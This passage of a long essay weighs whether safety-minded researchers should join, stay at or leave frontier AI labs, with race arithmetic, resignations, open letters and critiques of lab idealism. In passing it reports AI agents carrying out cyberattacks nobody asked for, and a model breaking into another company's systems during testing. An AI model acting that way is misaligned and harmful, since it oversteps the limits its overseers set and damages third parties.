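If a careful lab has a 30% chance of leading, and the risk would be 10 percentage points lower with it in the lead than with a rival, its entry removes 3 points of risk on average. If its entry also adds 3 points by intensifying the race, the total risk is the same as it would have been without the lab. More generally, entry helps only if the lab's chance of leading, multiplied by the reduction in risk if it leads instead of a rival, exceeds the added race risk.

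The overall level of danger drops out of this rule. Someone who believes the two risks are 60% and 50% should make the same decision as someone who believes they are 20% and 10%. A terrified researcher can therefore have as good a reason to join as a mildly worried one, if they agree about the gap. Small changes to the other numbers matter much more:

| Situation | Chance of leading | Safety gap | Added race risk | Risk after entry |
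|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 10 points | 3 points | 20% |
| The careful lab is a stronger competitor | 50% | 10 points | 3 points | 18% |
| It is less careful than its founders think | 30% | 4 points | 3 points | 21.8% |
| It leads more often, but by racing harder | 50% | 10 points | 6 points | 21% |

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He said the company had spent six years trying to manage this tension and had made many mistakes.

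### Which of the numbers are in dispute?

The chance of leading is probably the easiest to estimate. Anthropic has become one of the strongest competitors, so its founders' bet that it could lead looks better than it did at the start. But the bet depends on who leads when the systems become dangerous, and that could still change.

People disagree much more about the safety gap. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and Carlsmith agrees that it made sacrifices in the past to avoid pushing the frontier. But Carlsmith also thinks every company on track to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, is relying on a plan no better than getting lucky or having weaker AIs solve the safety problem in a hurry. Two labs with the same inadequate plan might differ in risk by only a few percentage points.

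Commercial pressure could shrink the gap further. Anthropic set out its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* in 2023. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complained that the company had said nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay as implying that nobody inside the race, which would include Anthropic, can be trusted to slow it down.

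It is not even clear whether a faster race raises or lowers the risk. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI has argued that developing AI quickly and releasing it in stages gives society time to adapt, which is better than meeting an extremely powerful system all at once. A related worry is that if researchers hold back while the supply of computer chips keeps growing, someone may later be able to make a sudden jump. On this view, hurrying now could lower the risk. 80,000 Hours takes the general point seriously, but notes that Sam Altman weakened OpenAI's version by pursuing huge ventures to increase the supply of computing power, since these could add to the surplus of chips that makes a sudden jump possible.

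The simple calculation also leaves out what Amodei considers the main benefit of Anthropic's existence, which is that a careful company should make its rivals more careful. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

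In the original example, suppose that this influence lowers the risk by 2 percentage points whenever a rival leads. The risk after entry becomes 0.3 × 13% + 0.7 × 21% = 18.6%, so a careful lab can do some good even when it loses. There is a little evidence of such influence. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied its safety measures to the dangers of its models, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within a year. But a written policy is easier to copy than the willingness to follow it when that is expensive. Carlsmith observes that companies can revise these voluntary policies, which limits how far anyone should rely on them as competition grows.

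### Can every lab say the same?

Any lab can make the race argument about itself. Suppose three new labs each believe that they are the careful one, with a 40% chance of leading and a safety gap of 10 points. Each expects to remove 4 points of risk and add 3, so all three enter expecting to lower the risk overall. If they are no safer than the existing rival, their entry adds 9 points and the risk rises from 20% to 29%. Their beliefs can't all be true, since three labs can't each have a 40% chance of leading, and they can't each be safer than the other two.

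This doesn't refute the argument, because one of them might really be safer. But it does make a lab's belief in its own carefulness very weak evidence, and applicants will hear a lot about that belief. 80,000 Hours warns that most staff will be honest about the good they think their company does, but that they work there partly because they believe in it. It suggests looking past statements to actions that involve sacrifice. Anthropic can point to a few. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing anything, and in 2026 it promised outside evaluators access similar to its employees'.

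Another objection is that even a careful lab should follow the rule it would want every lab to follow, which would surely be a rule against racing. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Some philosophers think that people who reason alike should cooperate in such a case, because each can expect the others to reach the same decision. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but thinks it fails here, because statements by some competitors suggest they would race whatever anyone else did. Anthropic therefore can't count on them to reach the same decision if it holds back.

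The race argument is a good reason for one lab not to shut down alone, but it doesn't justify refusing a joint slowdown, which Carlsmith supports. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the race argument altogether.

The likelihood of a joint slowdown also depends partly on the labs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a long critique of Amodei's January essay, quotes Amodei as calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September, Amodei was writing that "We must slow the pace", because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He still thought a complete halt was neither feasible nor desirable, but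 he now proposed limits that democratic governments and companies would agree on together.

Within eight months, one of the best-placed people in the industry had changed his mind about how much slowing was worth attempting. This affects the calculation because 20% is the risk if a rival races ahead unopposed. If governments and labs could reduce it to 8% by agreeing to slow down together, an engineer would have to ask both whether her employer is safer than its competitors and whether her work makes that agreement more or less likely.

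### Safety research on the strongest models

A safety researcher may join a frontier lab because it has the best models, without caring much who wins the race to build advanced AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the need for research on such models as a major reason for the company's existence. The most serious problems, such as an AI that deceives its developers, might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only with large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers, so the systems must be able to argue well. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will also require studying them.

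Anthropic's founders admitted that safety research that needs frontier models can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe, but that researchers who stay far behind the frontier may learn too little. They said they generally kept their capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up AI development.

Anthropic also described three possible worlds, and the case for joining is different in each. If safety turns out to be easy, a safety researcher mostly helps useful products arrive sooner. If safety is hard but possible, her work might prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic expected to do the most good in this world. If safety is practically impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and she should help prove that it is impossible and warn others. In that world, a researcher who keeps improving the product until there is proof may do more harm than good.

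Anthropic said in 2023 that it should always act as if it might be in the worst of these worlds until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but that this would depend on better evidence of imminent danger. Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof. His criticism is partly unfair, because the 2023 statement was about how a company should treat its own models, while Amodei was writing mainly about laws that would bind everyone. But a researcher who joined because of the 2023 statement could reasonably have wondered whether the leadership still thought that way, at least until Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

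By then, Amodei had added an argument about timing. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. He compared studying alignment in them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are an almost endless source of insight. That supports the claim that safety research needs strong models. It also suggests that the most valuable period for this research has just begun, and that rushing through it would be a mistake.

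80,000 Hours thinks joining a lab often helps researchers get access, because insiders may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. But it also lists government institutes and non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. If other labs follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, people will be able to do more of this work without helping to build the models. Access would then be a weaker reason to join a lab for research that only requires examining models, though it would still apply to research that requires changing how a lab trains them.

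### Careful people on the inside

Carlsmith was hired to help write the document that describes what Claude should value and how it should behave, which is work that outsiders can hardly do. He raised the objection that this work might not be important because the most dangerous AIs would probably ignore their instructions, however well written. He answered that even an obedient AI could cause a disaster by following badly chosen instructions, like King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. He also thought the line between obeying and disobeying could be blurry enough to matter.

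Because of this, he did not treat the question of whether Anthropic does more good than harm as decisive. He thinks it probably does, though he is less sure than he would like to be. But he knows safety researchers at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful, and still believes they are right to work there. He argues that a person who joins an organisation usually adds to whatever it is already doing, but that some jobs work against it.

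This defence covers only some of the people who work at frontier labs. 80,000 Hours recommends considering roles in safety research, in security, and in designing the rules for releasing models. It advises people to avoid most others, including capabilities research, marketing, fundraising and sales, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It also warns that some companies have suggested that candidates for safety roles try out for different ones. And it doesn't accept "someone else would do it anyway" as an excuse for doing harmful work.

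Another reason to join is the hope of influencing the company's decisions. 80,000 Hours says that an employee can become part of an organisation's "conscience" by raising concerns and, if necessary, resigning, but that this should be a bonus and not a main reason to join. More recently, its *What should you do next?* told people already at frontier companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon". The two pieces of advice are compatible, because influence can be a poor reason to take a job and still be worth using once someone has it.

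In a passage quoted in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Karnofsky explains how he would decide whether to pause if he ran a lab. He would see no good reason to pause if there were a strong case that the AI was safe, however capable it was. If it could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would refuse to be part of it. If it might be able to take over and might want to, he would decide mainly by asking what a pause would achieve. He might stop if other labs or governments would respond, but he would see less point if they would laugh and carry on.

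This is consistent with the race argument, but it also makes that argument uncomfortable for anyone who joins a lab to help it stop in time. The cases a lab will face are probably the uncertain ones, and in those a rival's determination to continue would be a reason for the careful lab to continue too. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any case for the company that relies on it making crippling commercial sacrifices.

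None of this requires much confidence in the lab. Carlsmith describes the job as an experiment that he will abandon if he decides it was a mistake. 80,000 Hours asks for something closer to commitment from applicants, who should be able to resist social pressure, keep friends outside the company, and be financially and psychologically ready to quit.

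## The case for refusing or leaving

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned, a step 80,000 Hours tells lab staff to be ready to take. He was 27, had studied mathematics, and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so his work had made models more capable and he couldn't describe it as safety research.

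Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprinted the statement in full. In it, Coxon criticized his two employers for different reasons. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." In his view, people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first. His account of Anthropic weakens the case for joining a lab more than his account of OpenAI does because, if he is right, a company can fill itself with people who understand the danger and still not slow down. Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, partly agreed. According to Nolan, he thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

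Coxon called the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He added that it "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available" to "speedrun alignment", which means rushing to solve the problem of making superintelligence do what people intend.

Coxon thought there might well be better ones. During testing, an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and he believed that such warnings had made an agreement between American labs more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", but he did not ask them to resign.

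Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to coordinate the pace of its releases. These statements address the charge of carelessness better than they address Coxon's main point, which was about who should have to justify the race.

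### Why the builders carry the burden of proof

The invented numbers from the race argument help to show what Coxon is asking for. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a less careful rival leads unopposed, 18% if a strong, careful lab races against it, and 8% if labs and governments slow down together. Suppose also that a joint slowdown can happen only if the careful lab stops racing and works for one instead. If its chance of success is q, the risk after it stops is:

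8% × q + 20% × (1 − q) = 20% − 12% × q

This is below 18% whenever q is more than one-sixth, so the lab should race only if it is at least 83% sure that a slowdown would fail.

Amodei would reject the second supposition, because he argues for joint limits while keeping Anthropic at the frontier, where he thinks it has more influence. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown even while the careful lab races, the risk from racing falls to 16%, and stopping is better only if it raises the chance of a slowdown above one-third. The case for stopping therefore depends heavily on whether a lab can race and negotiate at the same time.

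Other numbers would give other thresholds, some quite low, so expected outcomes alone don't show that builders need *extraordinary* confidence. Two other points support Coxon. First, a lab that loses control of a superintelligence may not get a second attempt, whereas one that pauses needlessly can usually start again, although it may lose its lead and some patients will wait longer for cures. Second, the people who judge that there is no alternative to building have careers that depend on that judgement. We make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, rather than making patients prove that it is dangerous, partly because the companies know most about it and partly because they have the most to gain from a favourable answer.

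### Bengio's letter

A month later, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked for more than Coxon had. His open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that he did not mean to judge those who stay, and he granted that they have real reasons, especially their access to far more information and resources than the public has. He also admitted that he had played down the dangers for years because he loved the work.

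Bengio began by asking lab staff to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity "towards the brink", and ended by telling anyone who truly prioritises safety to leave. These requests aren't fully consistent, since someone who prioritises safety might have a good reason to stay. He presumably thinks such reasons exist but are now almost always too weak.

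Bengio's evidence is mostly about how the companies behave. He argued that their safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He had just spoken at the UN Security Council about recent incidents in which developers lost control of AI agents, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had given similar speeches. Altman told the council that "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio answered that the heads of the big labs do not act as if they believe they have a choice.

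He rejected both common versions of the race argument, that the United States must beat China and that each American company must beat the others because only it would use the technology morally. He argued that neither country and no company is prepared to build AI safely. This doesn't quite refute the race argument, which only requires that one lab be safer than another. But if even the safest lab is unprepared, most of the danger remains when it wins, and anyone who can help bring about a slowdown would do much better to spend their time on that.

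Bengio did not expect enough regulation in time, even though the companies ask for it. He recalled that in 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He meant this as a warning, though a defender of the labs could as easily cite it as evidence that rivals don't stop.

He invites people who leave to join organisations like LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it that month. The letter is therefore partly a recruitment appeal from a founder who believes in his own project, as founders at every frontier lab do. LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one source of pressure. But OpenAI also began as a non-profit, so this is a reason for some hope and not much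 of a guarantee.

### What happens to safety research inside a lab

Many safety researchers will feel that Bengio's letter is aimed at somebody else, because they don't make models more powerful, or don't mean to. Refusers answer that a lab steers safety work towards what its products need, even if nobody orders it. Managers and customers reward research that improves the next model, so the lab does more of it, while research that might give the company a reason to stop gets less support.

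The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers wanted it to make models do what people intend, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell. Engineers might likewise use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to make models cheaper to run. Another safety method, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people check the work of AI. Refusers point out that its more ambitious forms need systems as good as human researchers, so somebody would have to build those systems before anyone knew how to align them.

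Someone who refuses to work at a lab can admire the safety research that labs have published and still expect the next researcher hired to contribute more to the product than to the hard problem of safety. She may also doubt that this researcher needs the lab, since anyone who can get hired at a frontier lab can probably do good research elsewhere, where no confidentiality agreement will keep their best findings inside one company.

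Safety work can be profitable and still save lives, as seat belts did while helping to sell cars. So to make this argument, refusers also have to show that labs neglect unprofitable safety work, and for this they rely more on incentives and anecdotes than on measurements.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, draws the harshest conclusion. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argued that a safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do more harm than good. He gave four reasons:

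- **Complexity.** Safety researchers are trying to invent general ways to contain AI systems while other engineers keep making those systems more complicated and connecting them to more of the world. Ellen thinks the researchers can't catch up.
- **Entanglement.** Methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers build products, and colleagues who hear about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it.
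- **Competition.** A company can change direction after someone joins. OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, for example, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can then give a researcher work she never signed up for, and dismiss her if she refuses.
- **Safety-washing.** A lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

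Ellen's argument depends heavily on the claim about complexity, which he hardly defends in the essay. If the claim is true, safety research outside the labs is hopeless too, so it is a reason for nobody to build advanced AI and only indirectly a reason to change employers. His evidence that labs reassign safety staff was also weak. He had heard secondhand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers help prepare Gemini for release, and he said he couldn't confirm it.

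Safety-washing is a better reason to avoid labs specifically. Awkwardly, the researchers with the best reputations for integrity lend their employer the most credibility. Even a researcher who does excellent work that runs counter to her organisation's tendencies, as Carlsmith hopes to, can't easily prevent the organisation from benefiting from her reputation.

A staff member of 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that the organisation disagreed and that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Ellen then raised a fair complaint about its job board, whatever one thinks of the jobs themselves. The board described lab posts as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and readers could click straight through to apply without seeing any of the organisation's warnings.

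### A standard borrowed from bridges

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 wanted to create superintelligence as fast as possible, now argues with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that if anyone builds it, everyone will die. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compared AI developers with structural engineers, who generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious failure over fifty years below 1 in 100,000. Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe is 10,000 to 25,000 times as high.

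Bridge engineers calculate their figure from measurements, while Amodei's is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes matters worse, because a guess can be too low as easily as too high. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses letters from worried engineers, and puts the chance of running into trouble at 20%, which should not give anyone much comfort.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the leaders of AI companies can't describe even a mildly detailed plan for the technical problems that researchers have known about for over a decade. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith, who both work inside the labs, thinks Anthropic has an adequate plan. People at the labs can hope that their work will produce one, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce superintelligence first.

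Engineers have often learned from fatal mistakes. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and his apprentice later developed better safety precautions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a similar mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

The comparison with bridges is imperfect, though. If an engineer refuses to build an unsafe bridge, the town usually just goes without one, but if a careful lab refuses to build advanced AI, a worse lab may build it anyway. Soares (2026) has since conceded in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if you can do it more safely than your competitors. He is confident, however, that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater responsibility to do everything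 they can "to change the circumstances".

Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short of this standard. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei, by Soares's account, changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately. One evasive television answer is weak evidence, particularly as Amodei called in writing for a slowdown the same month. But Soares's standard is useful for people who stay, since they can ask what their lab is doing to end the race as well as how safely it is racing.

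### Risk without consent

A researcher who refuses to work at a lab because she expects bad consequences should change her mind if she becomes convinced that the lab lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. Someone who refuses because people haven't consented to the risk can accept the same numbers and still refuse. By taking part, she would help expose 8 billion people to a lethal risk they never agreed to, and she doesn't gain permission to do that because a rival would expose them to a larger one.

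People routinely impose risks on strangers without asking them. Any driver might kill a pedestrian, but the risk from one journey is tiny, most people benefit from roads, and elected governments set speed limits and take licences away. A frontier lab creates a far larger risk, by its own staff's estimates, and no public authority has approved it.

The labs' best answer is that people would agree if asked, since nearly everyone would choose an 18% risk over a 20% risk. Doctors use similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient who would die without surgery. But the public is conscious, so governments can ask it, and they could offer a joint slowdown as a third option. The 18% is also the lab's own estimate of how careful it is, whereas other people have checked a surgeon's qualifications.

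A defender of rapid AI development might add that people dying of diseases that AI could cure have not consented to delay. This argument has some force, but most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new deadly danger than to be slow in rescuing them from an old one, although a strict utilitarian would see no difference.

Taken literally, the consent objection would forbid almost every technology, because one person could veto it by refusing to agree. Bengio's remark that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" has a similar problem. A more workable version requires approval from legitimate public institutions, which might license a project if its developers showed that the risk was low enough. Carlsmith comes close to this when he says no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined Anthropic anyway, so he evidently treats this as a demand on governments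 rather than a bar on taking the job.

The objection also applies much more to jobs that directly help create the danger, such as Coxon's old post, than to jobs that mostly don't, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. A refuser may still consider a tester complicit if the tests serve mainly to reassure the public while the race continues.

### Leaving as a public signal

People can also refuse in order to send a signal to others. Resigning is more persuasive than complaining because the person gives something up. Within a day of Coxon's post, Hubinger and Marks had publicly confirmed parts of it, and as Nolan observed, earlier resignations from AI labs had not led senior colleagues to speak out in this way. But the signal requires an audience, so an engineer who leaves quietly for a better-paid job sends almost none, even if her private reasons were the same as Coxon's.

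On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics tried to send such a signal from outside. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter.

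The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and moral philosophers such as Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. They also include Soares; Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who had declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares and Verdon almost certainly disagree about the danger. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signatories rarely agree but all see a threat in any firm that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The list is good evidence that many different people distrust Anthropic, but not that they agree about extinction.

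The signatories also did not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. The organisers singled it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the target as a disconnect between "branding" and conduct. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the stronger claim that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed" (quoted in Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026).

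According to Constantin, the Center said that in February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitments to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it first published in 2023. The Center also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The change to the pause commitments is the most relevant accusation for someone considering a job there, because the case for a careful lab depends on its willingness to stop even when stopping would hurt its business. An applicant should therefore lower their estimate of the safety gap.

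Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company has sought a "race to the top on safety" and remains true to its vision. On the day of the share sale, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Neither remark addresses the specific charges.

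Amodei had answered similar criticism more fully in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled some other matters better. He listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including supporting a Californian AI safety law, applying strict filters against biological weapons, and delaying its Mythos model. He also repeated his argument that Anthropic has more influence at the frontier. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were costly but still thought Anthropic's safety culture inadequate.

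### If the worried people leave

The obvious objection to refusing or leaving is that people who worry less will do the work instead. A commenter on Ellen's essay argued that if a safety-minded candidate turns down a job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it, and the safety-washing will continue slightly less effectively. Beliefs also spread within organisations, so people at a lab will take the idea that their work could kill everyone more seriously if colleagues keep warning them about it. The commenter thought this was a reason to take even capabilities jobs.

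Departures could greatly reduce the share of worried people at a lab. If 300 people in a lab of 1,000 are seriously worried, and all of them leave, and only a tenth of their replacements are worried, that share falls from 30% to 3%. Refusers have to accept that this would be a loss if those 300 people were restraining the company.

Coxon says people at Anthropic already understand the stakes, and race anyway because they expect their competitors to. If he is right, the lab loses little restraint when worried employees leave, and their number matters less than people who argue for staying suppose. This is the refusers' best answer, but it relies heavily on one man's description of a company with more than 5,000 staff. Worried staff might also be preventing worse decisions that outsiders never hear about.

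Ellen answered that it is a mistake to think about one job at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs and said openly that the work had turned out badly, a whole community would learn that it needed to restrict that work. He wrote that he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. He seems to think that politicians and customers would trust such a lab less and might act sooner. This is also a gamble, because the sketchy-looking people would be in charge of very dangerous systems until somebody acted.

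Bengio's answer is less risky, because researchers who took his advice would keep working on safety after leaving the labs. A lab may replace a good researcher within weeks, but LawZero or a government institute may gain someone it could not otherwise have hired.

Researchers who refuse the work because people haven't consented to it don't have to show that their replacements would be better, just as a doctor who won't take part in an experiment on unwilling patients doesn't have to show that her replacement will be gentler. For those who refuse because of the consequences, the decision depends on who would replace them and what they themselves would do instead.

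## The case against relying on the builders' idealism

People who stay at frontier labs and people who leave them both tend to assume that a great deal depends on the builders' consciences. Some critics think the builders' idealism is part of the danger, because it helps a few companies gather power. Others have nothing against idealists but don't think a dangerous technology should depend on anyone's character.

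### Idealism as a source of corporate power

When the journalist Karen Hao began covering OpenAI in 2019, she thought its people were the good guys. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, she compares the company to a colonial power. In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, she argues that AI companies take artists' work, people's online posts, and land and water for data centres, and that they pay workers in poorer countries very little to clean up the data. She says the companies defend this as the old empires did, by promising progress and pointing to rivals they must beat.

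Hao thinks the idealists are sincere. She told Big Think that she took the talk of utopia and doom for rhetoric until she met people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing everyone they loved. In her view, OpenAI's mission puts "blinkers" on sincere employees, who come to believe that the end justifies the means. Her best example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. She says the staff most afraid of AI led that decision, but still wanted to advance quickly while releasing nothing, to gain time to make the model safe.

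Hao's evidence is substantial. The Nation (2025) counts more than 90 current and former OpenAI staff among her interviewees and says she also drew on company memos and Slack messages, though the company gave her little direct access. These sources are a good basis for describing how people at OpenAI talk, but a weaker one for establishing why the founders started the company. Hao says Elon Musk and Sam Altman wanted to dominate AI in Google's place and came up with a good story to justify it. But they could have wanted to beat Google and also sincerely feared what Google would do. She has also watched employees' beliefs shift dramatically after they joined, and blames echo chambers, though some employees may have changed their minds because the models kept getting better.

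Hao also wrote, wrongly, that a proposed Google data centre in Chile could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population used. According to Undark (2025), she had misunderstood a unit and the figure was about 1,000 times too high, although the corrected demand still exceeded what all the residents consumed. Hao (2025) published a correction. The mistake doesn't affect her interviews, but it is a reason to check the book's environmental figures before repeating them. Her description of AGI as "largely rhetorical" has also become much less convincing, since models are now far more capable.

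Hao also argues that people who warn of extinction strengthen the companies by making AI seem all-powerful and something only a tiny group should control. That criticism is fair to those who responded by founding labs, but less so to Yudkowsky, whom she names, because he now wants every lab to stop.

### The ancestry of the idea

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the race for AGI to a family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these are hopes of improving on human beings, settling space and creating superintelligence, and movements devoted to better reasoning, doing the most good and protecting the far future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the moral framework behind much of the race for AGI grew out of eugenics. Gebru's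 research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Gebru and Torres rely mainly on intellectual history. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that profit explains why Google and Microsoft put money into AI labs, but not why anyone founded the labs. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a long history in these circles, and Yudkowsky helped get the company founded and funded. This history is good evidence about where the labs came from, but much weaker evidence about the people who work in them now. Gebru and Torres concede that many employees reject these visions or have never noticed their own closeness to them.

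Their most useful point is that some writers in this tradition count our posthuman descendants as part of "humanity", so they could see *Homo sapiens* disappear without calling it extinction. Two researchers who both promise to save humanity might therefore want very different things. Jasmine Sun, a writer who interviews AI researchers off the record, described one whose greater worry was that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after superintelligence arrived. But Sun said she didn't think this belief was common in the labs.

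In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label picks out premises that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For example, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect AI to decide the future, though Yudkowsky wants to halt it and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, and that if AI might cause extinction within 30 years, people should worry about it whatever they think of space colonies.

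Brennan is right about this. A 5% risk of killing 8 billion living people is reason enough to worry, and an idea's origins can't show that it is false. But Brennan's reply mostly doesn't answer the complaint about power. A small group with shared and largely unexamined premises can be correct about the danger and still have no right to choose everyone's future. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records a related charge, that well-off people fear extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them as soon as anyone else. This may explain why some idealists, however sincere, pay so little attention to the Kenyan data workers.

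### Who checks the believers' reasoning?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), the information scholar Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues study how the AI safety community produces its beliefs, examining its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. They call it an "epistemic community", with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge, and argue that it fuses moral convictions with claims about facts.

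They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and decides to work on AI risk at a company that builds language models. In her spare time, she reads about safety research on the same forums. Nobody has lied to her, but the people who taught her what to value also taught her what to expect from AI and which jobs to take, so she may find it hard to notice if they are wrong.

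Most fields, including medicine, train newcomers this way to some extent, so Ahmed's team would need a comparison to show that AI safety is unusually closed. The team describes practices and institutions but doesn't measure whether members reason worse than other people. Still, outsiders have some reason to worry. Ahmed told Hendrix that forum users had suggested not mentioning a project's links to effective altruism. She called for the kind of disclosure we expect when tobacco companies fund research. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists arrive already holding AI safety views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder criticism, that the field may have lost some of academia's strengths when it built its own institutions.

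The critique also has a weakness when applied to current events. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears seem to take over public debate at least once a year, and blamed "broken metaphors" for both the panic and the hype. But one trigger Sinha names is the security incident at Hugging Face, which a better metaphor wouldn't have prevented.

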